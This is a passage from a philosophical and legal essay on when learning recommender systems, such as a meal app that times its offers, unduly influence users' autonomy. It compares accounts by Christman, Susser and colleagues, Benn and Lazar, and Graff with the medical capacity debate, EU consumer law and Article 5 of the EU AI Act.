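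*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two versions of the hierarchical account by how they respond to the regress. It calls Frankfurt's version structural and places Dworkin and the philosopher John Christman among the defenders of a procedural version. (It argues that both have trouble with how people attribute autonomy to one another in practice.) Roughly, in a structural theory, a person's autonomy depends on how her desires fit together now, while in a procedural theory it also depends on how she came to have them. The choice between them determines what evidence someone needs to judge a recommender. A structural theorist could interview Nadia today, but a procedural theorist would also want the app's records for the past year.

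### Christman's three conditions

Christman's version dates from 1991, and Aylsworth quotes it in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to how it was developing, or she would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not, or would not, depend on factors that inhibit self-reflection.
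3. Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The conditions avoid the simplest form of the regress because they don't require Nadia to approve of her own approval. They require only that she would not object to the process that produced her desire if she understood it and were thinking reasonably clearly. Christman sets the standard of rationality low so that ordinary shoppers can meet it, though a brainwashed cult member may not and young children probably cannot.

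Aylsworth points out that the test keeps much of what is attractive in Frankfurt's view. A woman who wants to be rid of her desire for junk food would presumably resist if she noticed advertisers strengthening it with constant ads, so the desire is not autonomous. The test also covers desires on which a person has no settled view, such as Nadia's for the nightly milkshake. She never resisted it, but she never attended to it either, so whether the desire is autonomous depends on what she would have done if someone had shown her in March how the habit was forming.

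Aylsworth developed two cases to show how Christman's test differs from Crisp's. In one, Maya gets all her news from social media sites, whose algorithms choose whatever will keep her there longest. The sites hold a detailed psychological profile of her and begin to show her stories and advertisements that play on fears she is not conscious of. She buys products she doesn't need, and although she can give reasons for each purchase, she is really acting on those fears.

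Ricardo also gets his news from social media. When his favourite site prompts him to say what he would like to read, he answers that above all he wants a wide range of viewpoints, but in practice he sticks to a few partisan outlets. The site has detected his strong, unconscious desire to be sexually attractive, so it shows him advertisements that subtly suggest well-read people have more sex appeal. Ricardo starts reading more widely. When asked why, he says he enjoys the articles.

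On Aylsworth's reading, Crisp must condemn both sites, because each produced a desire by working on something its user could not see or weigh. Christman's test can distinguish between them. Maya would have resisted if she had understood what the sites were doing. Ricardo might not have, because the site was helping him do something he had asked for. Aylsworth compares him to Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist. If the hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear, it would be odd to say that he has undermined her autonomy.

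Aylsworth claims only that Ricardo could be autonomous, since Ricardo might be appalled to learn how the site had influenced him. For an influence to respect a person's autonomy, the person must be able to accept both its end and its means. Aylsworth would happily let an app play on his pride in an unbroken streak of German lessons, but he would not accept threats of violence to get him to exercise. He would also need to ask where his wish to exercise came from, because he might have absorbed an unhealthy ideal of how bodies should look. He thinks most manipulative advertising fails this test, since few people would agree to have desires planted in them for someone else's profit.

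Ricardo's case is harder than the comparison with Samantha suggests, because she chose hypnosis, while he only answered a question about what he wanted to read. Nobody asked him whether the site could use his vanity to get him to read it. If a platform's operators relied on what users would accept without asking them, they could convince themselves that users would accept almost anything.

Christman's test has another weak point when the influence is slow. Someone could show Nadia the history of her app, including the captions it tried, the ones that sold more burgers and the badge for her fiftieth order. She might feel that the company had manipulated her, or she might agree with the captions that she had been joyless about food. But the app helped to form the outlook from which she now judges its history. The second condition is supposed to deal with this by excluding influences that inhibit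 reflection, but a badge may bias her reflection without inhibiting it. With a learning system, there may also be no clear history to show her, only thousands of small adjustments, many of which it made in response to other people's behavior.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats secrecy as central to manipulation, which it defines as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision.

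The rationale for treating hidden influence as undue is that people can take account of an influence they know about. Persuasion gives someone reasons to consider, while coercion removes her acceptable alternatives. Coercion is usually wrong, but in both cases she knows she is being influenced and understands why she acts as she does. A hidden influence leads her to act for reasons she cannot recognise and perhaps towards ends she has not chosen. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who advertises only to people he suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. On their account, this would be wrong even if the advertisement contained only his name and address.

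They also hold that manipulation harms people even when it helps them reach their own goals. If a bad habit you had fought all your life suddenly vanished, you would be pleased, but you might also be confused and suspicious. Whatever the result, the manipulator has damaged the process by which you decide. Ricardo is therefore worse off in one respect even if he enjoys the articles and would have endorsed the aim. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh this harm and justify manipulation, as when someone's life is in immediate danger, but they expect such cases to be rare.

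Here they and Aylsworth really do disagree, and I suspect neither side can win by definition alone.

Ricardo has lost some autonomy if autonomy requires understanding one's own motives, but he may have lost none if it requires only being able to endorse how they arose.

The secrecy test is harder to apply to Nadia. She can see the photograph, the discount and the one-tap button, and she knows that the company wants to sell her dinner. But she cannot see that the app has learned to show them together at half past eight, when she is tired. Whether that makes the influence covert depends on how much of it a person must be able to discover. Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation might come in degrees, which seems right for her case, though it means that the test will not classify every screen as either manipulative or not.

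### Benn and Lazar on individuals and groups

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, reject the requirement that manipulation be secret. Many weaknesses can be exploited just as effectively when people know about them. Benn and Lazar offer a sufficient condition instead. Influence is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals, for example by preying on her emotions, passing whims or biases. Nadia's burger case meets this condition whether or not she understands the app.

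They think such manipulation is more serious the more likely it is to succeed, and the worse the chosen option is than the one the person would otherwise have taken. By both measures, most online advertising is a minor wrong, because it has little effect on any one person and usually only a purchase is at stake. But they regard it as a serious wrong when what recommenders show people changes their whole view of the world.

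Benn and Lazar worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, which has a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a noticeable effect on a group. Suppose a new layout raises each user's chance of ordering a burger tonight by one percentage point. Hardly anyone has much to complain about, but across a million users the company sells about 10,000 more burgers.

Benn and Lazar argue that an attempt to influence someone wrongs its victim less if it was unlikely to succeed but did than if it was almost certain to succeed. Suppose one scheme is almost certain to work on one person, while another has a 1% chance of working on each of a hundred people and works on one of them. A failed attempt is almost as wrong as a successful one with the same odds. So if the second scheme wronged its victim as much as the first did, the ninety-nine people it failed to influence would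 each have nearly as strong a complaint as the first scheme's victim, which Benn and Lazar find implausible.

The argument is convincing for an advertisement shown to everyone, but less so for a system that learns. A layout with an average effect of 1% may still work nearly every time on a few people, and a learning system tends to find them and keep showing it to them. Nadia accepts 40% of the app's burger suggestions. She would have ordered some of those burgers anyway, but the app's influence on her is not an unlikely effect that happened by chance.

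Benn and Lazar think the deeper problem is the power of a few companies that control both the data and the systems that act on it. Outsiders cannot find out how well those systems work, and each user's separate consent does little to make the arrangement legitimate. They think that judging automated influence from the individual's point of view largely misses this problem. Their argument bears on who should define success for Nadia's app, but it does not settle whether she has a complaint about tonight's burger. A company could wrong her in this way even if a legitimate public body supervised it.

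### Influence without an intention

Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that this requirement causes problems when the influence comes from a learning algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its staff, and a company's public statements are poor evidence of what it intends. Perhaps no employee intended or even foresaw the effect. Whether an algorithm can intend anything is even more controversial.

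Dropping the requirement causes a different problem, which Graff illustrates with a woman called Alice. One evening she scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and becomes dissatisfied with her own evenings at home. An advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. The site's algorithm had learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing photographs like these. Suppose instead that her friend Brandon happens to message her at that moment, asking whether she wants to go to the concert. Her state of mind is the same and she decides just as badly, but Brandon has not manipulated her.

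Graff discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues that would distinguish the two cases without mentioning intentions. Something counts as manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in, whereas the site arranged her feed as it did because that arrangement gets clicks. Graff thinks the proposal is promising but hard to apply, because nobody can explain the particular outputs of a complex neural network. But the proposal may only require knowing that the system keeps whatever has brought clicks in the past, which an engineer can know without being able to explain why Alice saw one photograph before another.

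In Graff's own view, undue influence is a kind of negligence. An influence that predictably puts people's autonomy at risk is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. Someone who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can prove that the asbestos caused a particular cancer. Similarly, a critic of a platform need not prove that it undermined Alice's autonomy on a particular occasion.

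Graff sets out two conditions of autonomy. First, a person must be able to act for considerations that really count in favour of what she does. Someone who goes to a dentist for pain relief, not knowing that he bribed his way through dental school, is mistaken about her reasons. False news stories and irrational fears mislead people in a similar way. Second, her decisions must fit together with her commitments, projects and plans. Alice had decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. A concert is a good reason to go out, and missing one lesson hardly matters. But if the site detects her insecurity every evening and offers her something to do about it, her evenings will stop reflecting her own plans, even though she had a reason for each outing.

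This second condition describes Nadia's situation well. A burger is tasty and cheap, so she has reasons to order it, but they are not the reasons she has decided to live by. Graff does not require her to keep that decision forever, just as Alice may give up French as long as she does so knowingly. He worries that someone who keeps failing to follow a plan may come to doubt the plan, and then her idea of who she is. Once that happens, her choices match her commitments again, so a test that checked only whether they match now would detect no problem.

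Graff admits that his account provides no sharp boundary and that his examples illustrate the risks but do not prove that they occur. The account therefore depends on evidence about what platforms do to people over time. It also needs a baseline, because Graff counts an influence as harmful only if it leaves people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be, and friends, shops and tiredness already pull people away from their plans.

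### Undue influence in consumer law

European Union law does not count most of the cases above as undue influence. In European private law, a person can usually escape a contract she signed because of coercion, unlawful threats or deception. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive adds protection for consumers against undue influence, which it defines as a trader exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The Directive also sets a threshold for how much the practice must affect an average consumer's choices. Courts may consider the timing of the practice, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

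Whether influence counts as undue depends largely on whether it involves pressure. A burger at the top of a screen tempts Nadia, but she can scroll past it, and being tired at half past eight is not a grave misfortune. Maya might have a slightly stronger case if her fears arose from something serious, such as an illness, and the site knew about it. Even then, showing her a product would not ordinarily count as pressure. The Directive treats some other cases as misleading practices. If a restaurant paid for the top place in search results and the app did not clearly disclose this, the app would break the rules even if it pressured no one.

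There are good reasons not to treat recommenders in general as manipulative, however much they influence people. Someone has to decide what goes at the top of a list, users know that shops want to sell things, and most suggestions are easy to ignore. A truthful label such as "bestseller" gives people relevant information even if it also plays on their tendency to follow the crowd. The case is different when a ranking secretly follows criteria users would not expect, when a system detects that someone is anxious and uses the moment to sell to her, or when it offers loans or medicines to people in difficulty who are reading about something else.

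In those last two cases, a brief disclosure may not help much. "We recommend this meditation app because you are stressed" tells the user that the system has detected her stress, but not that it predicts she will accept a higher price because she is desperate for relief.

The argument that suggestions are easy to ignore holds for a single suggestion, but it is weaker for an app that makes one every evening and changes its approach whenever the user declines. The law also focuses on transactions. Someone who lets a subscription service choose her next film makes no new contract, so private law largely doesn't address the choice, though it may matter a good deal to her if she had meant to go to bed.

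### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to Maya, Ricardo and two stages of Nadia's story. In the first stage, she orders a burger while wishing she wanted the stew. In the second, after a year of captions and badges, she approves of wanting burgers.

| Test | Nadia, still wanting the stew | Nadia, now approving | Maya | Ricardo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Arrington) | Undue | Not undue | Not undue while she stands by her purchases | Not undue |
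| No hidden manipulation without good reason (Crisp) | Undue if the method is hidden | Undue if the method is hidden | Undue | Undue, unless his own request is a good reason |
| Acceptable history (Christman) | Undue | Depends on her response to the history | Undue | Depends on whether he would accept the method |
| Hidden exploitation (Susser and colleagues) | Partly hidden, so uncertain | Partly hidden, so uncertain | Manipulative | Manipulative, though a benefit might justify it |
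| Weakened decision-making (Benn and Lazar) | Manipulative but minor | Uncertain, because her goals have changed | Manipulative, usually minor | Uncertain, because it serves his goal |
| Real reasons and coherence (Graff) | At risk if it becomes a pattern | At risk if the app wore down her commitment | At risk, because she acts on fear | Coherent, but he acts on a false suggestion |
| EU consumer law | Not undue, no pressure | Not undue, no pressure | Probably not undue | Not undue, no pressure |

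The philosophical tests agree most on Maya's case. The sites' influence passes the endorsement test only because she does not know what moved her. If she found out, she would probably disown the purchases, and the result would change even though the sites had done nothing new. That is a good reason to prefer Christman's version, which already depends on what she would think if she knew.

The disagreement about Ricardo is partly about the method and partly about missing information. Nobody knows whether he would accept what the site did, but the site could have asked whether he wanted encouragement to read more widely, and told him that this could include appeals to his vanity. If he had agreed, his case would be much closer to Samantha's. The appeals might then have worked less well, but some people keep up their language lessons to maintain a streak even though they know the streak is meant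 to keep them practicing.

Asking Nadia is less useful once she has come to approve of her burgers, because the app has helped to change her. Her old wish is some evidence against the app, but she may have dropped it for good reasons. Graff's approach has an advantage here because it does not require judging her present desires. An investigator could ask whether the company tested captions that made people feel foolish about eating well, whether it kept the ones that led to the most sales, and whether it could have foreseen how a year of them might affect people.

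## How the seriousness of the decision changes the judgement

Suppose the company behind Nadia's meal app starts offering credit, and its software learns that she is also most likely to accept a loan at half past eight. One evening the app shows her a photograph, a discount and a one-tap button, as it does to sell her burgers, and she takes out a 5,000-euro loan. Most people would object more to the loan than to a burger, even though the software used the same kind of screen and chose the same time, when she is tired. They could have three different reasons.

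The threshold claim is that the same influence can be acceptable when little depends on a decision and violate autonomy when a lot does. The severity claim is that the burger screen already violates Nadia's autonomy, and higher stakes make the violation worse. The evidence claim is that the more depends on a choice, the surer other people should be that it is her own before they act on it.

Everyday standards seem to support the threshold claim. A countdown clock beside a pizza offer is slightly tacky, but the same clock on a consent form for surgery would be outrageous, and the hospital could not defend it by pointing out that pizza shops use them. A comparison with theft supports the severity claim, since taking ten euros and taking ten thousand are both theft, but the second is worse. Benn and Lazar also think manipulation is more serious when it leads to a worse choice.

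The evidence claim depends on how much harm a mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a choice is not really Nadia's own, *H* the harm to her if the company acts on it anyway, and *c* the bother of being asked something like "Do you really want this?", with *H* and *c* both measured in euros. If asking always reveals whether the choice is her own, it is worth asking whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. Suppose the bother is equivalent to losing 50 cents, an unwanted burger leaves her 9 euros worse off, and an unwanted loan costs her 600 euros in interest and fees. The company should then ask about the burger if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 18, and about the loan if it is above 1 in 1,200. This calculation doesn't assume that the screen affects her any differently in the two cases.

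### The sliding scale in medicine

Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued for about forty years over a similar question: should the level of ability a patient needs to make her own medical decision depend on the risk? A patient can decide for herself only if she has decision-making capacity, also called competence, which is roughly the ability to understand her options, weigh them and communicate a choice. If she lacks it, someone else decides for her. These abilities come in degrees, so someone has to say how much is enough.

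The ethicist James Drane proposed in 1985 that the standard for judging a patient competent should depend on the seriousness of the decision. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, sets out Drane's three standards. To accept a treatment with small risks and a large benefit, a patient need only be conscious and able to express consent in some way. To accept a dangerous treatment that is her only chance of recovery, she must understand her situation and the treatment, but she need not be able to evaluate it critically in light of her values. To refuse a treatment with low risk and high benefit, she must also be reflective and self-critical. Under these standards, a woman with severe dementia could accept an antibiotic for a urinary infection but could not refuse it.

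The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar sliding scale. In a passage quoted in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026), they hold that as the expected harm of a choice rises, the patient needs greater abilities and others need to be more certain that she has them. They thought this best balanced letting people decide for themselves with protecting their well-being. The English judge Lord Donaldson expressed the idea in 1992: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required".

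Some psychiatrists work this way. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

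That outcome may well have been right, but it is odd to call it a discovery about her abilities when the new information was about food. Critics of the sliding scale object that risk does not change how able a person is. Bromwich and Millum give the example of a juggler who can manage three balls but not four. The fourth ball makes the task harder, but making the balls more dangerous would not change what she can do. They grant that some decisions are harder than others, but they attribute this to complexity, which often doesn't match the level of risk.

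In one example, a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment has acute appendicitis. She wants surgery because she understands that it will probably save her life. Her doctors also offer an extra X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. To decide about that, she would have to weigh a small chance of catching a mistake against a tiny long-term cancer risk and an insurance charge, and she can't follow this however often they explain it. She agrees because it sounds like a good idea. On a sliding scale, she could count as competent to decide about the X-ray, which she doesn't understand, because the risk is low, and incompetent to decide about the surgery, which she does understand, because refusing it would be very dangerous.

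The bioethicist Mark Wicclair raised a related objection in 1991. To decide about a treatment, a person needs to understand the consequences of both accepting and refusing it. He therefore found it odd to say that accepting takes much less ability than refusing. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, likewise define competence as the ability to make a certain kind of decision, whichever way the person decides.

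Ian Wilks, another ethicist, replied with the example of a tightrope walker who often falls. Wilks says this walker is competent to perform with a safety net but not without one. His skill is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the risk. Schöne-Seifert answers that these are different tasks. The walker has enough skill for a performance that may end in the net, but not enough to cross a rope without a substantial chance of falling. Besides, the medical question is about competence to decide, so a closer comparison would be someone choosing whether to perform without a net, who has to judge his own skill and understand what a fall could do to him.

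Brock had a better reply. He and Buchanan understood a finding of competence as a decision about who should have the final say. It need not be purely a measurement of the patient's mind, so it can reasonably take the consequences into account. But the rule that doctors must respect competent choices then protects patients much less than it seems to. If doctors can find a patient incompetent partly because her choice is dangerous, they can overrule her without admitting that they are overruling a competent adult. Schöne-Seifert objects to this hidden paternalism and would prefer a fixed standard, so that doctors who override a competent choice do so openly.

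Measuring the risk is also a problem. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, in *Risk and Capacity*, quote the legal scholar Elyn Saks, who asked of the sliding scale, "who is to define harm?" A doctor may see a refusal as reckless because he doesn't share the patient's religion, or her view of what makes life worth living. Under the sliding scale, patients who disagree with him would then have to meet a higher standard of capacity.

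### Varying the evidence instead

Shipsides and colleagues separate three things that could rise with risk: the ability a person needs, the evidence others need of that ability, and the effort they put into finding out. They imagine two men with head injuries who each want to make a speculative investment, one with a tiny fraction of his savings and the other with nearly all of them. If only the evidence needed rises with risk, both men need the same ability, but a judge would want clearer proof of it from the man risking nearly everything. Bromwich and Millum's objection about ability doesn't apply to this version, because we can demand stronger evidence that the juggler is able to juggle without requiring her to juggle better.

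English law has not settled on a stricter judgement for more serious decisions. In 2008, in a case about taking a child into care, the House of Lords held that the seriousness of the consequences does not change the standard of proof. Shipsides and colleagues conclude that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not vary the required ability or the standard of proof with risk. But the Act lets assessors spend more time and consult more experts when the risk is high, and a serious decision may also require the person to understand more information.

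Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, defend making the threshold for capacity depend on risk, while *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, from the same year, argues that the standard approach to capacity is altogether wrong.

Nadia has capacity throughout, but the juggler still matters to her case because the objection applies to influence as well as ability. If the app bypasses her judgement at half past eight, it does so whether the button orders a burger or takes out a loan. Raising the stakes doesn't make a screen bypass her judgement unless it also changes how the screen affects her. It might, because a loan has terms to read and compare, so a one-tap button cuts off more thinking than it does with a burger. But then the extra complexity explains the difference, as it does for the X-ray.

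The threshold claim is more plausible if it concerns the company's conduct. If undue influence is a kind of negligence, as Graff argues, a risk to someone's autonomy can be acceptable when something outweighs it. Saving Nadia a few seconds might justify a small risk that she orders a burger she didn't want, but it would not justify the same risk that she takes out a loan she didn't want. The company can therefore wrong her in one case but not the other, even though its screen influences her in the same way in both.

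### From a song to a vote

How much is at stake depends on the size of the harm, whether the person can undo the decision, and how close the decision is to her central aims.

| Decision | Possible harm | Reversibility | Closeness to central aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Very small | She can skip it | Usually distant |
| Meal | Small, barring allergy or illness | She can't undo it, but can choose differently tomorrow | Usually distant, closer for someone with a resolution |
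| Loan | Large | Costly to undo | Indirect, because debt limits her other plans |
| Medical treatment | Anything from trivial to fatal | Sometimes impossible to undo | Often very close |
| Vote | Tiny for the voter, possibly large for everyone if many votes shift | Final until the next election | Close for many people |

These ratings are for typical cases. A meal was a serious matter for the woman with anorexia, and it would also be serious for someone whose religion forbids the meat in it.

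Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and goes ahead unless she objects within ten seconds. Music services already do this with songs, and few listeners feel wronged. A meal app that sent her a burger this way would be presumptuous, and a bank that paid out a loan or a hospital that began a treatment would be committing a serious wrong. These cases seem to fit the threshold claim, that the same technique becomes a violation as the stakes rise. They fit the evidence claim at least as well, because ten seconds of silence is good enough evidence that someone is happy to hear a song but very poor evidence that she wants to borrow 5,000 euros.

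When an influence is already objectionable, it is worse if the decision is more serious. If software finds the hour when someone is least able to refuse and uses it to sell her a song, she has a small complaint. Her complaint is much larger if it sells her a loan, or a treatment she would have declined if she had been thinking clearly. Reversibility also matters, because someone who regrets an operation may have to live with the result.

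The seriousness of a decision depends on more than the harm it could do to the person choosing. By that measure alone, a vote would matter as little as the choice of a song, because a single vote almost never decides an election. But a ballot that filled itself in after ten seconds would be intolerable even if it predicted every voter's choice correctly, because a vote is supposed to be the voter's own judgement. Harm to other people matters too. The one-point effect that sold 10,000 extra burgers to a million users would move 10,000 votes in an electorate of the same size.

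### Small decisions that add up

A burger is near the bottom of any such ranking, but Nadia decides whether to order one many times a year. Suppose the way the app arranges its screen leads her to place two extra orders a week at 12 euros each, or 1,248 euros a year. If she would otherwise have eaten at home for 3 euros each time, the net cost is 936 euros a year, more than the loan's interest and fees.

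Nadia's 936 euros are spread over 104 decisions about dinner, each too small to be worth much thought, so she never has to consider the whole sum. The company, however, decides how the system will work and can look up what the average customer spends in a year. Since it sets a policy for the whole year, it would be self-serving for the company to judge the seriousness of its influence one burger at a time.

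Adding up small purchases can make anything look serious, so a large total does not show that Nadia was wronged, although repetition can make a wrong larger. If she buys two coffees a week at 4 euros each from a café on her way to work, she spends 416 euros a year there, and nobody thinks the café is violating her autonomy. If she is glad to have the coffee, or the burgers, the yearly total is just the price of something she likes.

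The total strengthens the case for checking. On the earlier figures, asking about every burger would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake were above 1 in 18. Asking once a year about the whole habit also causes 50 cents' worth of bother, but if it would end an unwanted habit, it is worthwhile even when the chance of a mistake is as low as about 1 in 1,900. This threshold is lower than the one for the loan, so the standard for checking is stricter.

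Money is also the easiest part to count. Nadia may care more about the 104 evenings when she did not do what she had decided to do, particularly if she concludes from them that she is bad at keeping resolutions.

### Steering Nadia towards salad

Suppose the company instead uses everything the software has learned to sell her salad, which she would like to want more often. It uses the same photograph, discount and half-past-eight timing as before, and she eats better. Whether this is acceptable depends on what is supposed to justify it.

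The company might say that salad is good for Nadia. The usual objection is that this is paternalism, interfering with someone's choices for her own benefit. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who developed a theory of second-order desires) describes a right of competent adults to make decisions about the character of their own lives. They may make poor investments, provided nobody deceives them, and smoke in private. Bromwich and Millum similarly hold that interfering with a competent person's autonomous decision for her own sake wrongs her. If Nadia has the right to eat badly, the company cannot justify bypassing her judgement by pointing to her cholesterol.

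Defenders of nudges reply that nobody is forcing her, since the burger is still on the menu. They add that something has to be at the top of the screen, as in the cafeteria, so it may as well be the salad.

This is a good defence of putting salad first, but not of everything a learning system might do to sell salad. The company has to show the options in some order, but it doesn't have to find out when Nadia is weakest, or keep a caption because it makes her ashamed of her weight. It also doesn't know what she had for lunch, so it may be wrong about what is good for her.

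A stronger justification is that Nadia wants to want salad. The company would be acting on her own judgement about her desires, so the complaint that it has substituted its judgement for hers would be much weaker. This justification also answers Saks's question, because Nadia herself has defined the harm.

Wanting a result is different from authorising someone to bring it about. A man who wishes he exercised more has not given his neighbour permission to hide his car keys. Nadia may want to learn to like salad on her own, or with help from a friend rather than from a company that also knows her credit limit. The company can learn from her second-order desire what result she wants, but not which methods she would accept.

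The strictest view is that the company may not steer Nadia at all without her permission. Bromwich and Millum's account of competence helps explain why permission matters. They distinguish a person's power to waive her rights by consenting from her claim that others not interfere for her own good. Someone with moderate dementia might have the power without the full claim. He could validly agree to give blood, for example, while his carers kept the authority to stop him joining a dangerous drug trial. Nadia has both, so she can object to being steered or waive that objection, for example by asking the app to hide burgers after six o'clock. Hiding them uninvited would be high-handed, but hiding them at her request is a service, provided she can cancel it.

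The harder an influence is to notice and resist, the more reasonable it seems to require the user's permission. Requiring it for every influence would be excessive, since even an alphabetical menu favours some dishes. Nadia's wish to want salad is reason enough to put salads at the top, where she can see them and scroll past. Timing an offer for when she is least able to resist it, or appealing to her vanity, requires her agreement, even if it would work better and she would probably be pleased with the result. Choosing dinner is rarely an emergency, but in an emergency a large enough benefit might justify acting without her agreement.

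A helpful company might also ask "Are you sure?" about burgers and never about salads. This resembles Drane's treatment of patients who refuse what their doctors recommend. It is a defensible way to decide when to ask, because Nadia has said she regrets ordering burgers. But the company can't treat her as unfit to decide only when she picks a burger. If she is too tired at half past eight for that choice to count as her own, she is also too tired for her choice of a salad to count.

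### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes the stakes part of its test for prohibited manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a). The Article 5 bans date from 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a practice must meet four conditions together to fall under the Act's ban on manipulative AI. First, someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, those techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them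 to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person affected, someone else or a group.

The words "or the effect" matter for systems that learn. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators widened the proposed ban so that it no longer depended on an intention to change behaviour. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human intends to deceive anyone, as long as the system uses manipulative techniques. A company therefore could not escape the ban just because its software discovered such a technique on its own.

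The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how the Commission reads the Act. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, another law firm's summary, lists personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. According to DLA Piper, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided it explains the system's objectives and how it works. Nadia's app could probably meet this standard by telling her that it ranks dishes by how likely she is to order them. It is much less clear whether the app would also have to tell her that it saves the discount for the hour when she finds it hardest to refuse.

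Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Arthur Cox reports that, under the guidelines, significance depends on the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, as well as how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Cumulative effects also count, so a company could not defend itself simply by pointing out that each burger costs 12 euros. A total of 936 euros a year may not be significant for someone on a good salary, but it might be for someone who is behind on the rent. A loan sold through a manipulative technique to a person in financial distress is much more likely to cause significant harm.

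The harm condition, like the severity claim, treats the stakes as separate from whether influence is manipulative. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* place manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm outside the ban, so the Commission accepts that a system can manipulate people and still be lawful under this article. Because the fines are so large, there is a case for reserving the ban for serious harm and leaving lesser wrongs to other laws.

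But the condition leaves out much of what might trouble Nadia. Software that manipulates her into eating salad without her permission harms neither her health nor her bank balance, so the ban would not normally apply. Nor would it normally apply to a year of captions that led her to give up her resolution, if she can afford the burgers and stays well. The types of harm that Arthur Cox lists do not include losing control over what one wants. A lawyer might argue that this loss is a psychological harm, but after a year of captions Nadia would say that she felt fine, so her testimony would not support the argument.

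## The user's capacity to reflect and self-regulate

During that year of captions, Nadia could have asked herself why she was losing interest in the stew, decided that the captions were a poor reason, and ordered it anyway. That would have been self-regulation, which means noticing an impulse and what prompts it, judging it against one's aims, and acting on that judgement. It takes more than the decision-making capacity that doctors assess.

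A failure at any point is enough to defeat her. Suppose the app pushes a burger on evenings when she would rather not want one, and she notices this 80% of the time. When she notices, she judges against the burger 90% of the time, and having judged against it, she orders something else 70% of the time. She then deliberately resists on 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, of those evenings. A message that made her notice every time would raise this only to 63%. Removing the one-tap button would do slightly more if it meant that she acted on her judgement 90% of the time. (The sum leaves out evenings when she orders the stew from habit, without having to resist anything.)

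### Noticing

Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds of inactivity unless the viewer changes the setting. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American users, half of whom turned autoplay off for between 10 and 17 days while the other half left it on. The researchers compared each person's viewing with the previous six months. Without autoplay, people took about 24 seconds longer between programmes, their sessions were 17 minutes shorter, and they watched 21 minutes less a day. The UChicago News article *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* quotes the view that five seconds is "hardly enough time" for viewers to revisit their original intentions.

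The participants knew that they had turned autoplay off, and knowing this may have made them watch more deliberately. Autoplay also follows a fixed rule, usually playing the next episode. Software that learns from users can choose when to make a suggestion, or remove any pause that reduces sales. Repetition could also reduce reflection. By the fiftieth evening, the photograph of the burger may be as familiar to Nadia as the app's logo, and she may give it as little thought.

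Software can also help people notice when they are watching mindlessly. Kim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, tested an app that periodically interrupted short videos with the viewer's live camera image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. In a laboratory experiment with 84 people, the self-related cues disrupted mindless viewing and helped people stop voluntarily. But participants most wanted to use the black screen, which the researchers had intended as a control. In interviews, participants said they preferred their faint reflection in it to the explicit camera image. People may soon uninstall a more confronting reminder, and a laboratory experiment cannot show whether they would still pay attention to any of these interruptions after a month.

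### Judging

Once Nadia notices the pull of the burger, she has to decide what she thinks of it. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues distinguish checking an attitude against one's other attitudes from checking it against new evidence. They borrow the example of Pat, a 70-year-old who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. His son's children are flourishing although their parents never married. Pat's attitudes are consistent and nobody manipulated him into them, but Niker and colleagues still think he lacks autonomy with respect to this belief, because he cannot revise it when experience gives him good reason to.

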